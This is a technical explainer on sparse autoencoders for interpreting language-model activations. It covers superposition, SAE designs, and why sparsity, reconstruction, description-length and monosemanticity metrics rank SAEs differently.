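# Why interpretability metrics for sparse representations disagree, and how to evaluate with several at once

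## What a sparse representation is and what an evaluator has to judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list it learns in training. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, so that a person could see what the larger network is representing by looking at the few directions in use. The usual measures of whether an SAE achieves this can rank the same SAEs in different orders, and a change that improves one score may leave another unchanged or make it worse. These disagreements come from what an SAE is meant to recover and how it tries to recover it.

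### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. One can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons, and a natural first step is to try to interpret them one at a time.

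Interpreting individual neurons works poorly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic unit would respond to only one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Similarly, a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

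The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). A feature is a concept that the network itself represents, and each feature has its own direction. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

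A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with d. Representing features with nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

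*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network stores two features in one number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are on, because h is then 0 and the decoder reads both as off. This happens with probability p², so the decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. Networks also learn arrangements like this during training. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were dense,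 but at 90% sparsity it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Toy networks show that superposition can happen, but it is less clear how much it accounts for polysemantic neurons in a real language model, since they can have other causes. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic even though the feature directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using a model that has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training thus favours the polysemantic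 neuron even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

An SAE assumes that activations are sparse sums of single directions, and it returns a reconstruction whether or not they are. Engels and colleagues, for instance, found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. No single direction can capture a circle, though Shi and colleagues note that correlated one-dimensional features could also produce one.

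### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, there is a long list of directions such that any activation vector is the sum of a few of them, suitably scaled. Finding such a list is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly connected superposition to this problem and used SAEs to solve it.

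An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with d entries, into a vector z with m entries, where m is usually much larger than d. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the first line, the encoder subtracts a learned offset b_dec from the activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix W_enc, which measures how well the activation fits that row's pattern, and adds a bias. Finally, the activation function σ sets most of the m results to zero. In the second line, the decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by the matching entry of z, adds up the columns and adds b_dec back. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and m is its width.

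Each of the m hidden units is a latent. A latent has a rule for when it fires, which sits in the encoder, and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction, which sits in the decoder. These are separate sets of weights, and nothing in the equations forces them to belong together. Training brings them into line by minimising a loss over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

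The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises dense activity, and in the original design S(z) is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a high λ pushes more latents to zero at the risk of losing information, while a low λ gives a more accurate reconstruction but a denser code that is harder to interpret. Many recipes add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

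Neither term in the loss refers to concepts, so inferring meaningful latents from a low loss depends entirely on the superposition hypothesis. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary that reconstructs them sparsely should consist of those directions. Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, and studied one with 4,096 latents closely. Anthropic's plain-language summary of that work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, reports that a blinded human evaluator rated the latents much more interpretable than the neurons.

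The common architectures differ mainly in how they make z sparse. A ReLU SAE, the original design, sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to shrink the rest. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*). A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, k per input on average, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes a value through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the firing decision, because an L1 penalty on the strengths makes them systematically too small.

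Designers also combine these ideas. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they were trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. At four layers of each model, users have to choose among SAEs with different sparsity levels and widths of up to a million latents.

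Early papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, used "features" for both the hidden units of an SAE and the concepts inside the model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish latents, the hidden units, from features, the concepts, because it is uncertain whether a given latent captures a feature. Counting latents also does not give the number of features. Google DeepMind warned that many latents in its first Gemma Scope suite probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

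### Why nobody can look up the answer

An image classifier is easy to grade against labelled test images, but nobody has such labels for the features inside a language model, and even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network might use properties that people do not yet understand. They tentatively chose the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

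Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning, but found none satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. It could favour SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once over sparser ones, and it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Bricken and colleagues instead combined manual inspection, the number of live latents and how often they fire, reconstruction loss, and toy models with known answers. Manual inspection is a weak test if it covers only the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns in such examples about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

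Researchers therefore work with proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for a property they cannot measure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE evaluations, point out that the sparsity and reconstruction goals used in training are proxies too. So when someone ranks SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, as most papers on new architectures do, they are scoring each SAE on the goal it was trained to optimise. As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues describe an SAE of unlimited width, with one latent for every activation vector it will ever receive. It could reconstruct every input perfectly by firing a single latent, yet it would explain nothing.

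### Five things a score may be about

No single score covers all five questions an evaluator can ask about an SAE: how many latents fire, how much information the representation preserves, whether a latent's firing matches one concept, whether its direction matches one feature, and whether the SAE is useful for a task.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input. It only counts them, so an SAE whose latents fired at random could hit any L0 target.

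To measure how much information survives, one can compare x̂ with x directly, or feed x̂ to the language model in place of x and measure how much its predictions worsen. The results can differ because squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the model may make little use of that variation. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and colleagues. An SAE trained on squared error used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

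A latent matches a concept if it fires only when the concept is present and does so every time the concept appears. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script that mostly met the first condition. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. When the latent was barely active, the figure dropped to 25%. The latent also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in a random sample, and a different latent fired in exactly those places. A score that measures only how often the concept is present when the latent fires would not detect these misses.

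How well a latent's direction matches a feature is a separate question from when the latent fires, because the direction depends on the decoder and the firing depends on the encoder. On synthetic data, where the true directions and firings are known, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scores the two separately and notes that the scores do not always peak at the same L0. In a real language model the true directions are unknown, so evidence about them is indirect. Shuffling the decoder's columns among the latents, as Chanin does to make a deliberately broken SAE, changes the latents' directions without changing which tokens they fire on. L0 and any score based purely on firing therefore stay the same, and the dictionary still contains the same set of directions, but the reconstruction is ruined.

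The usefulness of a sparse representation depends on the task and on the methods it is compared with. SAEBench includes tests such as removing knowledge of biology from a model without harming its other abilities. Success on such a test is valuable, but it is weak evidence about individual latents, because steering a few of them can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. A readable dictionary also doesn't guarantee an advantage in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents under scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and shifted inputs. In each condition, these classifiers did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression.

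An SAE can improve on one measure without improving on another. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ReLU SAEs with about half as many active latents, a large improvement by the field's standard measure. In a blind comparison, however, human raters found latents from the two about equally interpretable.

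## Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Almost every comparison of SAEs starts by reporting how many latents fire and how much of the activation the reconstruction preserves. Neither measure requires labelled data, and Karvonen and colleagues computed both in about nine minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card. But researchers define each measure in several ways, and an SAE that looks excellent under one definition can look mediocre under another.

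### L0 and the L1 penalty

L0 is the expected number of nonzero entries in the latent vector z. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, it also equals the sum of the latents' firing rates:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert z(x)\rVert_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which latent i fires. Very different values of p_i can give the same L0. For example, an SAE with 16,000 latents has an L0 of 50 if 50 latents fire on every token and the rest never fire, but also if every latent fires on one token in 320. The first SAE is a dense code in 50 dimensions, and the second is closer to what researchers want.

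Trained SAEs fall between these extremes. To see where, the evaluator has to look at the firing rates, so Karvonen and colleagues record the rate of every latent. Latents that fire very often tend to be harder to interpret, and latents that never fire waste capacity without affecting L0. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) cite an SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

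L0 also gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strongly active one. The L1 penalty in the original training recipe instead depends only on the total size of the activations. One latent at strength 10 and ten latents at strength 1 have the same L1 norm, but their L0 values are 1 and 10. Designers used L1 because a latent's contribution to L0 jumps from zero to one when it switches on, which leaves no gradient to follow. With L1, the SAE can lower its penalty by using fewer latents or by weakening the active ones, and the weakening is a side effect called shrinkage.

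Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single latent that has to reconstruct the value 1. With λ = 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + z, and the minimum lies at z = ½. The latent fires when it should and L0 is correct, yet the reconstruction is half the right size. To detect shrinkage in a trained SAE, they look for the factor γ such that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error. Solving for it gives

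$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and the single-latent example has γ = ½. Rescaling the output afterwards restores its size but may not correct all the harm from the penalty, which can also cause the encoder and decoder to learn worse directions during training.

### Comparing the activations directly

The most direct test of a reconstruction is its distance from the original. Mean squared error (MSE) measures that distance, and explained variance (EV) puts it on a common scale:

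$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \text{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

The vector x̄ is the average activation. MSE grows with the size of the activations, so MSEs from different layers can't be meaningfully compared. Explained variance removes the scale by measuring how much better the SAE does than always predicting x̄. Some papers use a different numerator. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square, which ignores any constant offset. An SAE that missed every activation by the same vector would get a perfect score on that version and a lower one on the version above.

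Cosine similarity, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports alongside MSE, compares only the directions of x and x̂. If an SAE returns exactly half of every activation and the activations average to zero, its cosine similarity is 1 and its explained variance is 0.75. The SAE's only error is one of scale, but a reader who saw only the explained variance might conclude that a quarter of the content was missing.

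None of these scores shows what the reconstruction misses. If an SAE always misses a feature of strength 1 that is present on one token in 10,000, this adds only 0.0001 to the MSE, even if that feature is the one the evaluator cares about. There is also no general threshold for a good enough reconstruction. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until explained variance fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an explained variance of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

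### Loss recovered and its baseline

Instead of comparing activations, an evaluator can ask what the language model does with the reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The evaluator runs the model on held-out text and records its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. A second run replaces the activation at the SAE's site with the reconstruction. A third replaces it with a vector of zeros, which is called zero ablation. Loss recovered places the second result between the other two:

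$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{ablated}}-H_{\text{spliced}}}{H_{\text{ablated}}-H_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction spliced in is 2.5, and the loss under zero ablation is 12.0. The SAE recovers 9.5 of the 10 points of loss that zero ablation adds, or 95%. If replacing the activation with its average instead of zeros raises the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE recovers 2.5 of 3 points, or 83%, even though the loss with its reconstruction is unchanged.

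Zero ablation inflates scores because a layer full of zeros is unlike anything the rest of the network normally receives. A poor SAE with a spliced loss of 6.0 would still score 60% against it, even though replacing every activation with the average would raise the loss less. Against that mean baseline, the SAE scores −33%. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4. An SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure, but the model's loss with the SAE spliced in matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

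*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation for this reason, and adds that zeros can disrupt how many models track word position. SAEBench and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, among others, still use zero ablation. The choice cannot change the ranking of SAEs tested on the same model, site and text, because they share the same original and ablated losses and differ only in spliced loss. But it does affect comparisons of percentages across layers, models or papers. Reporting the plain increase in loss, 0.5 in the example, avoids this problem.

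Cross-entropy has a blind spot of its own, since it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The spliced model can do worse at one position and better at another, and the changes cancel in the average. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole probability distributions at each position. It is never negative, so nothing cancels. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* normalises it in the same way as the loss:

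$$\text{KL score} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{spliced})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{ablated})}$$

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends KL divergence for checking that the model's uncertainty survives the splice, though its main results include only MSE.

### When reconstruction measures disagree

Within one family of SAEs, error on the activations and damage to the predictions usually increase together. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, varied the width and found a clean power law between MSE and both measures of damage. The relation was less consistent across training methods, because their TopK SAEs did less damage than SAEs with other activation functions at the same MSE.

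In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) separated the goal of reproducing activations from the goal of preserving the model's output. They trained three kinds of SAE, each with 46,080 latents, on a middle layer of GPT-2 small. Ordinary SAEs learned to reproduce the layer's activations, with a penalty on active latents. End-to-end SAEs had the same kind of penalty but learned only to keep the model's output distribution close to the original. The third kind learned to match both the output and the activations at all later layers. The researchers then picked one SAE of each kind so that all three had a similar increase in loss.

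| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the SAE's own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model output (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE matches the ordinary SAE's loss with 40% of the active latents, but its MSE is much worse, at its own layer and at every later one. Both comparisons are correct. An ordinary SAE uses some latents to represent variation that the model hardly uses. An end-to-end SAE can leave that variation out, but it can also produce the right output through computations in the later layers that differ from the original model's, which would mislead someone trying to explain that model. The third kind of SAE was designed to prevent this. It kept most of the reduction in active latents, and its errors in the later layers were close to those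 of the ordinary SAE. Training end-to-end took between 2 and 3.5 times as long.

A single score cannot capture the structure of the reconstruction error. Early work by Gurnee suggested that SAE errors were pathological, because they raised the model's loss more than random perturbations of the same size. This result depended on the baseline, as with ablation. The effect disappeared when two follow-up studies replaced the random perturbation with a step towards another real activation.

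In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how predictable an SAE's error is. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted a linear map from each activation x to the SAE's error x − x̂, and tested the map on held-out activations. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. A plausible reason is that when an SAE has no latent for a feature, that feature's whole contribution stays in the error, where a linear map can predict it.

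In the middle layers, the nonlinear error, which the map fails to predict, stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error alone, these reconstructed it poorly and their latents were less interpretable. The nonlinear error also accounted for a share of the increase in loss proportional to its size. Two SAEs with an explained variance of 0.80 can therefore differ in how much they would gain from a wider dictionary, which may recover much of the missing 0.20 if most of it is linear but will probably not help if most is nonlinear.

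Later work fits this reading. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text and compared them with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained up to 20% more variance, and their remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear, as expected if the general SAEs had lacked latents for medical features. Researchers have not yet settled what the nonlinear error consists of.

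### Reading the sparsity–reconstruction curve

An SAE can reconstruct its input better by using more active latents, so reconstruction quality and sparsity are hard to interpret separately. The standard remedy is to train each design at several sparsity levels and plot reconstruction quality against L0, which gives one curve per design. If one curve lies above another, its design reconstructs better at every L0, and the horizontal gap between the curves shows how many fewer active latents it needs for the same reconstruction quality. Two SAEs on the same curve differ only in how they trade reconstruction against sparsity, so neither is better.

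A fair plot of reconstruction against sparsity keeps the model, site, data and width fixed. Width matters because a larger dictionary offers more directions to choose from, which is why Gao and colleagues call comparing MSE across widths unfair. Rajamanoharan and colleagues deliberately gave the competing ReLU SAEs 50% more latents than their Gated SAEs, because Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train. The choice of reconstruction metric can also reverse a ranking. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs do much better than ordinary SAEs when the vertical axis shows the model's loss, but would do worse if it showed MSE.

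Curves can also cross, in which case the ranking holds only for a range of L0. A perfect score is trivial at both ends of the plot. At the right end, principal component analysis, which only re-expresses an activation along perpendicular axes, reconstructs perfectly once L0 reaches the model's own dimension (2,304 for Gemma 2 2B). At the left end, an SAE of unlimited width can have a separate latent for every activation, which gives it an L0 of 1 and zero error. No SAE can beat that score, but this one is only a lookup table, so understanding one of its latents means understanding just a single activation.

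No one trains such a table, but the same problem affects ordinary SAEs. Widening the dictionary generally improves the curve, whether the extra latents capture new concepts or only memorise finer slices of the data. The curve can also penalise SAEs for learning the monosemantic latents they are meant to learn. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) report in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that requiring latents to be monosemantic can never improve the best achievable curve and often worsens it. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly treat a good curve as necessary but not sufficient.

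### Description length as a single scale

The lookup table wins because the plot has no axis for the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to charge for it. They imagine sending a set of activations to a friend in two parts. The sender first says, for each activation, which latents are active and how strongly, and then sends the decoder, which turns those values back into approximate activations. The decoder goes only once, so with enough data its cost per token is negligible and the formula leaves it out. Naming one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits and its strength takes B bits, so the cost per token is at most about

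$$\text{DL} = L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary lowers L0, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. A published GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation strength needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw entries at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For the lookup table, Ayonrinde and colleagues give each possible 128-token sequence its own latent and calculate 13,993 bits. They multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to identify the latent by 7, as one of them explained in the comments on the online post *Interpretability as Compression*. The formula as written adds the 7 instead and gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the 1,405 for the real SAE.

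The formula has a gap, because it gives a low total to a smaller table that holds only the activations of a billion training tokens. Naming one of them takes 30 bits, which brings the total to 37 bits per token, far below 1,405. Measuring the error on held-out data rules this table out, because it reconstructs new text badly. So does counting the bits needed to send the decoder, which are no longer negligible. With one latent per training token, they add another 5,376 bits per token.

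Description length and L0 can rank the same SAEs differently. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE can use one latent for each concept, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The two versions reconstruct equally well, but the three-latent version has a lower L0 (0.19 against 0.20), as it always does if the concepts sometimes occur together. Specifying which latents are on takes 0.95 bits with three latents and 0.94 with two, so the two-latent version has a slightly shorter description length. If the concepts instead occur together on 9% of inputs, the three-latent version needs only 0.60 bits and has a clearly shorter description length, which is reasonable for a combination that common.

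Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

All of those SAEs had the same reconstruction error, and the method depends on this. An SAE that sends nothing has a description length of zero, so bits are comparable only among SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' definition, the evaluator therefore fixes a tolerance, trains a set of SAEs that meet it and picks the one with the shortest description. SAEs that someone else has trained rarely match so closely in reconstruction error. If a second GPT-2 SAE had an L0 of 32 at the same width, its description length would be 692 bits,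 but if it also explained less variance, the formula could not show whether the shorter description justified the worse reconstruction. The evaluator must also decide whether the tolerance applies to MSE or to the model's loss, and these two measures can disagree.

Fel and colleagues make SAEs with unequal reconstruction comparable by also counting the bits needed to correct the error. Their formula adds up the bits needed to identify the active units, encode their values, and correct the residual down to a permitted distortion, plus each token's share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. The method requires choosing that distortion, and they took theirs from the tests on DINOv3, where different tasks called for different levels. With 20% distortion allowed, dictionaries built from small groups of directions described the activations in fewer bits than ordinary SAEs did, and groups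 of two to four directions worked best.

Description length is easiest to apply when the explanations being compared reconstruct equally well. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* notes that one dictionary can explain the same activations in several ways with identical L0 and MSE, and proposes choosing the explanation with the shortest description. Description length has not become a routine score. Karvonen and colleagues explored a version for SAEBench, but it is not among the suite's eight metrics. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the approach offers a principled way to choose dictionary width and limit needless feature splitting, but leaves open whether the latents it selects are the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

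## Measuring whether a latent stands for one concept

An SAE can have a low L0 and a small reconstruction error even if none of its latents matches a concept, so researchers also score latents for monosemanticity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found no consensus on how to define or measure it, and proposed a new score in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. Existing scores compare a latent's firing with a written description, with labelled concepts, or with the similarity of the inputs that activate it.

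*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we distinguish the roles of the different criteria. Some criteria give inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal part in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A score based only on when a latent fires cannot establish the causal condition. Different scores also assume different levels of detail.

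### Predicting firing from a description

The most widely used score is the automated interpretability score, in which a language model replaces a human reader. Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B to briefly describe the pattern in 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked. A language model acting as judge, given only the description and a set of other texts, then predicted which of those texts activate the latent.

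*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting score as the share of texts for which the judge's prediction is correct. The score depends heavily on which texts the evaluator picks. Paulo and colleagues compared methods on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use 14 texts: ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most, and two sampled with probability proportional to activation strength.

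These two tests have different baselines. For a latent that rarely fires, a judge that always answers "inactive" will usually get ten of the 14 texts right, or 71%, but 50% of the balanced set. A judge that uses the description to recognise half of the activating texts, with no false alarms, scores 86% on the 14 texts and 75% on the balanced set. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test's texts activate the latent.

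A description's score also depends on which texts were used to write it. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for which the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths led to a broader description, which also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broad description scored 0.93 when the judge classified whole texts, and the narrow one scored 0.74. For another latent, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a clear description about food, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

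The buffer latent also shows why a high score is not evidence of a single concept. Its best-scoring description joins meanings that have little in common except the letters "buff". The score measures how well the judge can use a description to predict when the latent fires, and a list of unrelated things can work well for that.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions predicted activations less accurately as activations weakened, and that accuracy fell fastest for descriptions written from the strongest examples. An evaluator who both writes and tests descriptions on strong activations would miss this. SAEBench includes few weak activations among its 14 texts, so it would reveal little about a latent like the one for Arabic script, which was reliable when strongly active and mostly wrong when barely active.

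Random non-activating texts make the test easier in another way. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts rarely resemble the texts that activate a given latent. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only when the word refers to a river bank. The description "the word bank" is wrong, but it would get a perfect score if none of the random texts contained the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder counterexamples from the texts that activate similar latents.

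### Tokens, passages and effects

The score also depends on what the judge predicts. In detection, the variant that SAEBench follows, the judge decides whether a whole text activates the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. In simulation, the original method, the judge predicts the activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

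Paulo and colleagues computed all of these scores for the same 800 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.73 between fuzzing and detection and 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One latent, which fires on linking verbs such as "is" in "this is needed because", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its description identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the context. A latent for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise a marked address but not predict which part would activate the latent.

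When people rated 81 of the descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so reporting both is practical. If the two scores differ greatly, an evaluator can tell whether the description fails on the tokens or on the context.

A low score can come from a problem with the description, the judge or the latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes the description. In its main test, intruder detection, an evaluator sees several texts that activate a latent and must pick out the one that doesn't. Language models and people did well on largely the same latents. Across 56 latents, however, human accuracy had a correlation of only 0.50 with the detection score, so the two tests are not interchangeable. Strong activations were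 again easier to interpret than weak ones.

Some latents are easier to understand by what they do than by when they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. They therefore proposed scoring a latent's description by how well it fits the text a model produces when someone intervenes on the latent. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Comparing whole SAEs, Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between automated interpretability scores and success at steering.

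### Comparing firing with labelled concepts

If someone has already labelled texts by concept, the evaluator can do without descriptions and judges. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, use such labels for the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). They train a decision tree to predict from the latents whether a text contains a given concept. The latent at the root of the tree is the best single predictor, with accuracy a₀. They then remove this latent and train a new tree, whose root has accuracy a₁. They also let the original tree use more latents and record its accuracy c_i at each step. The score combines three quantities:

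$$\text{local}=2(a_0-a_1)\qquad \text{global}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_0)$$

$$\text{FMS}=a_0\cdot\frac{\text{local}+\text{global}}{2}$$

The local score is high if no other latent can replace the best one, and the global score is high if adding more latents barely helps. For a published SAE trained on Llama 3, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.05, which gives a local score of 0.10. The global score was 0.79, and the FMS was 0.34.

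That result is closer to an uninformative SAE's score than it looks, because such an SAE would score above zero. If no latent carried any information about the concept, every accuracy would be 0.5, the local part would be 0 and the global part 1, giving an FMS of 0.25.

FMS also tests only whether a concept is captured by a single latent, which does not guarantee that the latent responds only to that concept. If an SAE has two identical latents that both fire exactly when the concept is present, each is perfectly monosemantic. But removing one leaves the concept just as easy to detect, so the FMS is 0.5. Conversely, a latent for toxic language that also fires on recipes can score 1 if the labelled texts contain no recipes.

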